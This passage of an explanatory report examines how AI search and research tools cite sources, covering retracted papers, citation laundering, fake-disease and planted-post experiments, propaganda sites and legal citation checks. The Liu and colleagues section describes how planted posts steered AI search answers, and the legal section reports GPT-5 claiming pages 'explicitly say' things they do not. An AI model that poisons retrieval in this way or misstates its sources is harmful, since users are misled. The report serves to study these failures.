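A model's own knowledge can also be outdated, so trusting it more is not a reliable fix. The training data of Llama 3.1 ends in December 2023, before *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, so the model would probably give the *Chevron* rule from memory, and only a newer document could correct it.

Ahmed and colleagues found this problem in all 12 models they tested on medicine. GPT-4o correctly answered 100% of the questions about long-settled reversals but only 76% of those about recent ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 100% and 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder. Giving six open models the current document corrected 97–100% of their errors and did not make any of their correct answers wrong.

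Their counts can be used to estimate roughly how often retrieved documents must be current for following them to beat answering from memory. Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 recent medical questions correctly from memory. With the current document it got all 87 right, and with the outdated one it kept only 6 of its 64 correct answers. If a share p of the retrieved documents is current, always following them gives about 87p + 6(1 − p) correct answers, which is more than 64 when p is above 72%. The threshold for the weaker Qwen2.5-7B is 53%. These thresholds apply only to questions whose answers have changed, and they assume that an outdated document never corrects an error.

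A model with poor or outdated knowledge gains more by deferring to documents, which helps explain why some tests reward following even false passages. Ahmed and colleagues recommend testing both whether current documents correct a model and whether outdated ones mislead it.

### Retracted papers in a model's memory

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The paper usually remains available, and copies often lack the retraction notice. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a checked sample of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

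In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and the articles had attracted wide attention online. The models still answered no for 82% (GPT OSS 120B), 84% (Gemma 3 27B) and 88% (DeepSeek R1 70B) of the articles. Their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the text, so they may have relied on the abstract instead of what they had learned in training. When they did identify a retraction, the explanation was often wrong.

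Given the full text of 34,070 sound articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times, or in about 0.1% of the roughly 49,000 usable answers. Almost as many answers were unusable because they were missing or in the wrong format.

Other tests produced many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included retracted and sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones, compared with about 4.5% of sound papers by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots may have used the author's reputation as a clue, which was not possible in Thelwall's test, where the prompts left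 out authors' names.

### Tools with live search

Thelwall's results do not establish how a model behaves when it can look up a paper's status. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free online tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical, and asked five questions about each. Two requested an overview and relevant articles on the paper's topic, one asked for a summary of the paper, and two asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

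| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three are products made for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of these rely on their own databases and update them too rarely. The scoring was strict, since "heavily criticized" did not count as a warning. Paid versions may do better.

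MIT Technology Review tested research tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, Consensus used 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus later added retraction data from several sources, and in a new test it used only 5 retracted papers.

Some tools do warn their users. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on 93 retracted stem cell papers by asking which study had reached a given conclusion. ChatGPT-4o used the retracted papers in 74 answers and recognized the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognized it in 32. The same tool can also do well in one test and badly in another. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian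 Aaron Tay reports that Elicit and Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction when he asked about a single well-known retracted paper.

ChatGPT was still recommending retracted papers in October 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked it for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant", without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. It also recommended an immunology paper that a journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two chosen examples don't show how often this happens.

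### What retraction and date checks can do

A retraction check is simple in principle. A program looks up each cited paper in a database such as Retraction Watch's and removes or labels the retracted ones. A label is sometimes better than removal, because people may want to read about a famous fraud. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) turns this idea into a score for AI systems that do research:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

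An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95 even if its whole argument depends on that paper.

The check also works only after someone has found the problem and the journal has acted. Retraction Watch lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025. The researcher Anton Sokolov regards such figures as a measure of cleanup because they don't show how many bad papers remain (*Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users*, Daily Baltic, 2026). A retracted paper is also not always false. In Gracia's matches, 27% of retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, but 11% cited plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication, and a plagiarized result can be correct.

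Removing the claims from the model itself is harder. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) trained models to forget claims from retracted papers. One method reduced the open model OLMo's rate of exact answers from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on other questions about the same claims. Another method removed the claims more thoroughly from a Llama model, but its score on a general knowledge test dropped from 65% to 51%. Checking sources when the model answers is therefore more practical for now.

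Such checks depend on someone attaching the correction to the right text. Official databases often do this. The EU's legal website links laws to their corrected versions, and Crossref, a registry of scientific publications, lists retractions. Copies elsewhere may lack these links. Gracia found at least 124 errors in EU law that had been corrected but still appeared on web pages. For 113 of them, the page confirmed to contain the error was outside the EU's own sites.

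## Weak claims that gain respectable citations

Citation laundering makes a weak or unsupported claim look well sourced by attaching it to a respectable source. Often, an obscure page states the claim, a newspaper or journal repeats it, and later writers cite the newspaper or journal. Laundering can also happen in a single step, when an answer takes its content from one source and credits another.

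### How citations built a medical belief

Scientists gave weak claims undue authority by citing them long before chatbots did. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had stated that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. To trace how this belief had spread, Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and mapped the 675 citations they used to support it (*How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, 2009).

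Ten of the papers contained original data on the question. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven each had five or fewer, out of the thousands in a typical biopsy section.

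The four supporting papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain it, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. That laboratory's researchers made 104 citations to other original data on β amyloid but never cited one of those two papers again.

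Greenberg calls another mechanism amplification, in which papers support the claim by citing reviews and other papers that contain no data on it. Suppose a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review. Readers can then follow the references from a later paper to an experiment by 40 routes, although nobody has done a new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive routes grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 routes. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all routes.

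Some citations also misdescribed their source. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although the study found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of its five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing them in the other two. Another paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, but a later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations given for claims about this order of events, nine were to papers that did not discuss it.

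A strict support check should catch these misdescriptions, because the cited text does not state the claim. But it would pass a sentence that accurately reports one of the four supporting papers, or a review that repeats them, because it looks only at the cited text and misses the six papers the writer left out.

Greenberg studied a single belief and did not test experimentally whether it was true. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, later argued instead that inflammation comes before degeneration. Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained biased citations or claims that their sources did not support.

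### A nickname that began as a joke

A claim can also become its own source. In July 2008, a 17-year-old student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark". The student had made up the name as a private joke and cited no source. The phrase had not appeared online before.

Hundreds of websites picked up the made-up name. Several British newspapers used it in 2010, and a scholarly book from Cambridge University Press used it in 2014. At some point, the Wikipedia article began citing, as a source for the name, a newspaper article that had repeated it. Eric Randall exposed the hoax in *The New Yorker* in May 2014, and Wikipedia's editors removed the name.

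The table traces the name from text to text and pairs each text with a possible source. The last row is an invented example.

| Text | Source to check it against | Does the source state the name? |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper calls the coati a "Brazilian aardvark" (2010) | Wikipedia's article | yes |
| Wikipedia's article gives the name, now with a citation | a newspaper article | yes |
| A scholarly book gives the name (2014) | Wikipedia's article | yes |
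| A chatbot gives the name | the scholarly book | yes |

An entailment checker would return φ = 1 for every row. Only the original edit would fail, because it had no citation, but a program that scores the chatbot's answer does not check that edit.

Unlike a claim that a disease exists, a nickname can become true through repetition. Once enough newspapers have called the coati a Brazilian aardvark, some people will know it by that name.

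### A made-up disease in a medical journal

In early 2024, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania to see how false information passes through AI systems. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that they published two blog posts about it and put two fake studies on a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed.

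Within weeks, chatbots were describing a disease that researchers had invented, according to The Slop's *Researchers invented fake disease AI believed every word*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000.

Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the fake preprints as legitimate sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. The paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of a real condition that darkens the skin around the eyes. *Cureus* retracted it on 30 March 2026, after the journal *Nature* contacted them. Until then, a chatbot could have cited a peer-reviewed paper for a disease that does not exist, and the citation would have passed both a support check and a retraction check.

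Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that produces dubious studies for sale. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A guideline may cite a bad paper without basing any advice on it. But when the advice does depend on the paper, readers of an answer that cites the guideline can't tell that from the citation.

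### Which websites AI search cites

The people in these cases picked their own sources, but AI search tools pick sources for millions of users. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (October 2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues reported which sources these tools pick. They put 120 questions to ten platforms, four from the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six from the Chinese-language web. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

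The 20 most cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. Wenxin belongs to the Chinese company Baidu, whose sites accounted for 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, almost 14 times their share on the other platforms.

On average, 8.2 of the ten sites a platform cited most, and 12.7 of its top 20, publish posts from ordinary users. The count covers whole sites, so it includes YouTube even when the cited video comes from a university. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites, and found low or moderate barriers to both steps at 15 of them.

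They then tested whether new posts would reach the answers by publishing articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an established topic. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognize its content in an answer.

| Subject | Answers that cited the articles | Answers that repeated a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
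| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established topic | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates exclude platforms that never cited the articles on a subject, and they count only from the day of the first citation. Over the whole week and all ten platforms, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail. Eight of the ten platforms cited the invented concept within the week. In a follow-up with ten more invented subjects, nine appeared in the citations or answers of at least one platform. One platform was still citing the first set of articles four days after they were deleted.

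The posts did best on a subject that nobody else had written about. As in GopherCite's Red Bull case, nobody had published a denial, so the only available source was false. The experiment is much weaker evidence about subjects with plenty of good coverage, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that a post can reliably steer any answer its writer chooses. But the study identified 13 companies that already sell visibility in AI answers.

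### Propaganda sites and an AI-written encyclopedia

Liu and colleagues chose harmless subjects, whereas NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims already in circulation. One question in its August 2025 audit of ten chatbots was whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story came from a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and included an AI-generated recording of Grosu's voice. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated the story as fact and that several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Russian influence operation that runs false news sites. A support check would probably have passed those links, since the sites were spreading the story.

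Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, published a similar check in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about the claims they were investigating, just before publishing their articles. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most concerned fake or mislabeled images and videos, but one was Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, which it supported with links to fake news articles.

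Some models corrected themselves after Full Fact published, often by citing its articles, while others repeated the error. Google replied that the test had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI also objected that the developer channel differs from the ChatGPT most people use. Calculating an error rate from the 39 errors would require the total number of questions.

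Chatbots also cite encyclopedia articles written by other AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025. *The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, on subjects such as the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content has also turned up in Claude's answers.

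Grokipedia was still a minor source. The marketing firm Ahrefs found it in about 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%, compared with 2.9 million responses, or 21%, for the English Wikipedia. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports these counts and adds that the citations often come up on obscure or very specific questions, where readers are least likely to notice a mistake. A citation to an AI-written article can also look like outside confirmation when it only leads to another model's output.

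### Credit for the wrong publisher

AI search tools can also credit the wrong page. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight tools on excerpts from 200 news articles, asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that more than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. A support check could catch such an error by looking for the excerpt on the credited page.

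Copies are harder to catch because a faithful copy supports every sentence that the original supports, so the support score is the same whichever one the tool cites. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten cases, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The free version cited an unofficial copy in one case. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News for a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* describes an earlier Tow Center test in which ChatGPT linked to a site that had plagiarized a whole *New York Times* article. When a tool cites a copy, the original publisher loses the credit, and a reader who finds the story on two sites may think that two newsrooms confirmed it.

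The Tow Center ran each query only once, on tools that are now old, and few people use chatbots to identify excerpts. But the task was easy by design, because a Google search for any excerpt returned the original in the first three results. OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the Tow Center without addressing the specific findings.

The errors in the Tow Center's test were presumably accidents, but someone could also cause such errors on purpose. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) found that one planted source can lead a system to credit a false answer to a trusted source.

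### Tracing, counting and rating sources

One remedy is to trace each claim to its first source and judge the claim by that source. *Micropublications* (2014), which draws on Greenberg's work, proposes a format in which scientific claims carry machine-readable links to the claims, data and methods behind them, so that a program could follow them to the original evidence. But someone would have to supply the links, and newspapers rarely give references. Without links, someone has to read everything, as Greenberg did for one belief, though language models could now do much of this reading.

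Tracing citations back to their origin would have exposed the Brazilian aardvark and bixonimania, because both chains end in something made up. It would have helped less with the myositis claim, because those chains lead to real experiments but not to the six neglected papers.

Counting independent origins would have helped more than counting sources, if somebody had also searched for contrary evidence. The papers supporting the myositis claim received about 200 citations, compared with 13 for the papers that contradicted it. But only four papers with original data supported the claim, while six contradicted it. The supporting data came from one laboratory and the contrary data from at least three, including two papers from the laboratory that supported the claim. The Brazilian aardvark appeared on hundreds of websites and in several newspapers and a scholarly book, all of which traced back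 to one origin.

Programs can spot word-for-word copies fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether two differently worded articles drew on the same source. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI search platforms limit how many citations go to any one site, though they have not tested this. Such a limit would make it harder for a single site to dominate, but citations spread over ten sites can still lead back to one origin.

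Rating sources takes less work for each answer. A platform can exclude or demote sites with a record of publishing false stories, and the WebGPT paper partly credits such filtering for the system's results. Ratings should work well against the Pravda network, whose sites exist to spread propaganda. They work less well on sites where anyone can post, because one rating has to cover both a university's videos and an anonymous hoax. They also fail once a respected source repeats a false claim. Almost anyone would rate Cambridge University Press highly, but it published "Brazilian aardvark", an invented name for the coati.

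The main objection to ratings is that somebody has to make a contestable judgment about which outlets are reliable, and that judgment affects what millions of people read. In response to the reports about Grokipedia, OpenAI said it wants its search to draw on a broad range of sources and viewpoints, but also has programs to filter out sources with low credibility, according to Herter (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia used as source in ChatGPT answers*. These aims conflict whenever people disagree about which sources are credible.

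The objection that source ratings are political is weakest when a source's identity is faked. Whether a page imitates Digi24, or whether a preprint's author exists, is a question of fact, so a rating limited to such questions takes no political side. But it would miss most weak claims, because the papers and newspapers that repeated them were genuine.

Replacing human raters with a formula does not help much either. Greenberg ranked the myositis papers by authority, based only on who cited whom, with the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages. The ten highest-ranked papers all endorsed the claim.

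## Legal citations: the right case and the wrong page

A real decision from a respected court can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Lawyers cite earlier decisions for most of the legal rules they state, often pointing to a specific page, and they have a professional duty to check those citations. This makes law a good place to study whether a checker notices when a citation is real but does not support the claim.

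### What a legal citation asserts

An American lawyer citing *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* might write "217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)" after the case's name. The court's written decision, called the opinion, begins on page 309 of volume 217 of a published series. A federal court in New York issued it in 2003. The number 322 is the pinpoint, the page that should support the lawyer's statement.

By citing the case this way, the lawyer asserts four things:

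- The case exists at that place.
- Page 322 supports the statement.
- The statement is the court's own ruling and not its description of someone else's view.
- The ruling is still good law, meaning that no later decision has overruled it.

A database lookup can confirm that a cited case exists, but someone has to read the opinion to check what the citation attributes to it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real court filing that cited *Zubulake* correctly but credited it with the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable", which does not appear in the opinion.

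### A company's promise cited as a court's ruling

A quotation can also use a source's real words and still mislead. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools sold to lawyers. One of them, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, answered that in *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) "the court recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for their digital content in the online world Second Life. The sentence in the opinion is "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection." The court was describing a promise by the defendant, Linden, the company behind Second Life, and had made no such ruling.

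Several common checks would miss this error:

1. A database lookup finds the case.
2. A text search finds the words "participants' full intellectual property protection" in the opinion.
3. A similarity measure gives a high score, because the answer and the opinion share a topic and most of their vocabulary.
4. An entailment checker should reject the answer if it receives the whole sentence, since Linden and not the court did the recognizing. If the excerpt starts at "it would recognize", the checker cannot tell who "it" is.

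Even a strict checker can miss that a rule has been overturned. Lexis+ AI, a rival tool, described a California rule that let police search a car for a driver's identification papers, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. A court that overturns a rule usually has to state it first, so an excerpt from *Lopez* could fully support the answer.

### Fourteen model configurations and a changed page number

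Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, tested how well language models notice citations that do not fit, and presented the results at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. The study covered 13 models in 14 configurations, because GPT-5.4 ran both without reasoning and with high reasoning effort. The citations came from court opinions and from briefs, the arguments that lawyers file with a court. Verma kept only citations that directly support a legal statement, treated them as valid, and made faulty versions in three ways:

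- Unrelated case: the new citation is to a case from a different document.
- Neighboring case: the new citation is to another case mentioned earlier in the same opinion. The briefs did not include enough text for this version.
- Wrong page: the case stays the same and only the pinpoint changes, for example from page 105 to page 112.

The model received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation named no page. It had to decide whether the cited text supported the statement and give a reason.

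The models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases and 74–93% of the neighboring ones, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Even with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs. More capable models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, caught the fewest wrong pages in opinions.

A wrong page number is often a small fault, because the right case may support the statement a few pages away. The result still matters because each model had the text of the wrong page in its prompt and often accepted the citation anyway. The true catch rates may be somewhat higher, since a changed page can support the statement by chance. Three legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The figures for briefs are less precise, because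 at most 145 of those citations included a page number.

### When a shared topic passes for support

Verma examined the wrong pages GPT-5 accepted. In one example, a paragraph quotes a court's view that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites a case about investors in a Donald Trump casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in its context, but page 371 contains no such sentence.

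In another example, the changed pages came from a dissent, which explains why a judge disagrees with the majority and is not binding law. GPT-5 still accepted it as support for the rule that courts read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, though the dissent does not state that rule.

Verma concludes that the models treat a shared topic as support. A different page of the same case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same law, whereas an unrelated case is obviously off topic. GPT-5's stated reasons also made its errors harder to spot. In about two-thirds of its misses, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there.

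Some of the words GPT-5 reported may have come from its training. It attributed the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement" to one page of *SEC v. Chenery*, but this well-known line from the opinion is on a different page. If the phrase came from its training, GPT-5 was checking the citation against its memory of the case instead of the page.

An exact text search, the simplest way to score support, would have caught many of these errors without any legal judgment. When the paragraph contained a word-for-word quotation and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page, the quotation was missing from that page 92% of the time.

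### Stricter instructions and false alarms

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to look for any quoted words, to judge the cited page rather than the whole case, and to avoid claiming that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The table shows the results for court opinions. A false alarm is a valid citation that the model rejected.

| Model | Wrong pages caught: first prompt | Wrong pages caught: stricter prompt | False alarms: first prompt | False alarms: stricter prompt |
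|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 77.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

False alarms matter because most citations in a typical document are good. Suppose a document has 95 good citations and five with wrong pages. At these rates, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and the first prompt would catch about three of the five errors and reject about 12 good citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch about four errors and reject about 19 good citations.

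Verma argues that the stricter prompt makes models more suspicious in general rather than more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled, but fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because its detection rate for wrong pages rose 15 points while its false-alarm rate rose one point.

Search tools do not solve the problem either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs and let models look up the cases. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong pages, partly because free legal databases often lack the original page numbers. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. Some of the other flags were correct, because the checking also turned up more than ten real typos in citations that people had written before 2022.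 Some of the flags counted as false alarms in Verma's study may also have been correct.

Planted errors may also be easier to detect than naturally occurring ones. *AtomCite* (2026) found this for page citations in long documents outside law.

### How often legal research tools misuse real law

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale measured errors in the answers themselves. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the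 time.

Magesh and colleagues graded each answer for correctness and each correct answer for groundedness. An answer is "misgrounded" if it is correct but misinterprets the source it cites or cites law that does not apply. For example, an answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage would be misgrounded, because the right exists but comes from another case. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and correct answers without citations count as incomplete.

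| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to documents. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. The hallucination rates combine false answers with misgrounded ones, so they do not show how often a correct answer cited the wrong law.

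The definition of groundedness here is stricter than the support most benchmarks measure, because the cited law must also govern the question. An answer that accurately reports an overruled case therefore counts as a hallucination. Law that came from the wrong court, place or time, or that a court had since overruled, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 23% of Westlaw's.

### The companies' replies and later evidence

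Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. The gap between 90% and 41% is probably due in part to the questions. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult ones and do not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use, while Thomson Reuters based its figure on how its customers use the tool.

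LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics also objected to the first version of the study because it compared unlike products. The study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides, against Lexis+ AI, which searches case law. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results appeared.

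LexisNexis replied in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it does not promise "perfection" but does promise that all linked citations are "hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues consider this true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. They note that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still meet that standard.

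The companies have since released newer tools, and later tests of AI legal research have been more favorable. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialized products and a group of lawyers. It scored each answer's accuracy separately from how well the answer was supported. All four AI products outscored the lawyers but struggled with questions about specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part, so the test is weak evidence about the tools in the Stanford study.

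Briefs that attribute false quotations to real cases still reach the courts. In April 2026, a US appeals court found such quotations in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer tool. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court as saying that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer, who had left staff to supervise the AI's work. The court removed the lawyer from the case.

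### How often human authors make the same mistake

People also cite sources that do not support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citations in medical texts with their sources. Their term "quotation" includes paraphrases. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support the claim at all. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

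The rate has not improved since the 1980s. Jergas and Baethge (2015) reported a higher figure, 25.4%, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* because they counted differently. The newer method gives 17.0% for the older studies. Individual studies vary widely, so the average is only a rough guide.

The human error rate of 16.9% is the share of citations with errors, while Lexis+ AI's nearly identical rate is the share of whole answers with errors. An answer with three citations, each with an independent 8% chance of a serious error, would contain at least one such error about 22% of the time. The Stanford rates also include false statements with no citation problem, and medical authors may differ from lawyers. The figures therefore do not show that the tools cite less reliably than people.

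### What a weak checker does to the score

If the writer and the checker both accept a shared topic as support, the checker will approve the writer's errors. Lexis+ AI made this kind of error when it described the "equity clean-up doctrine", which lets a court settle related issues together, but cited a case that discusses only the "clean hands" doctrine, which concerns bad faith. Using another company's model as the checker may not help, since all 14 configurations in Verma's study were much worse at catching wrong pages than at catching unrelated cases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) graded by hand for a similar reason, arguing that it is unsuitable to let legal tools "check themselves".

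The effect on a support score can be calculated. Let e be the share of citations that point to a wrong page, r the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of good citations that it wrongly rejects. Then:

measured support = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − r)

For Claude Opus 4.6 with the first prompt on court opinions, r is 0.365 and f is 0.041. A system with wrong pages in 10% of its citations would score 92.7%, when an accurate score would be 90%. A system with no wrong pages would score 95.9%, so a real difference of ten points would shrink to about three.

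Simple programs can catch some errors that the models miss. A text search can confirm that a quotation is on the cited page, although the *Bragg* answer would pass this check. Legal databases also mark overruled cases with warning flags, but readers do not always see them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool removes citations to flagged cases after writing the answer, which would hide the source that most needs checking.

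A flag also applies to the case itself, not to everything the case describes. In a trial run before the study, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard as the current test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the old standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so the database showed it with a positive symbol.

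## Research reports by AI agents: working links under unsupported claims

Most AI systems that cite sources link to web pages. Deep research agents, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer, are language models that search the web many times for one request and then write a long report. These reports contain many links, and a reader who tries a few will usually find that they work and lead to pages on the right subject.

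In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested whether the linked pages also support the claims.

### Three scores for each link

The test has four steps:

1. An agent with web search answers a research question in a report with links.
2. A program splits the report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its links. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model.
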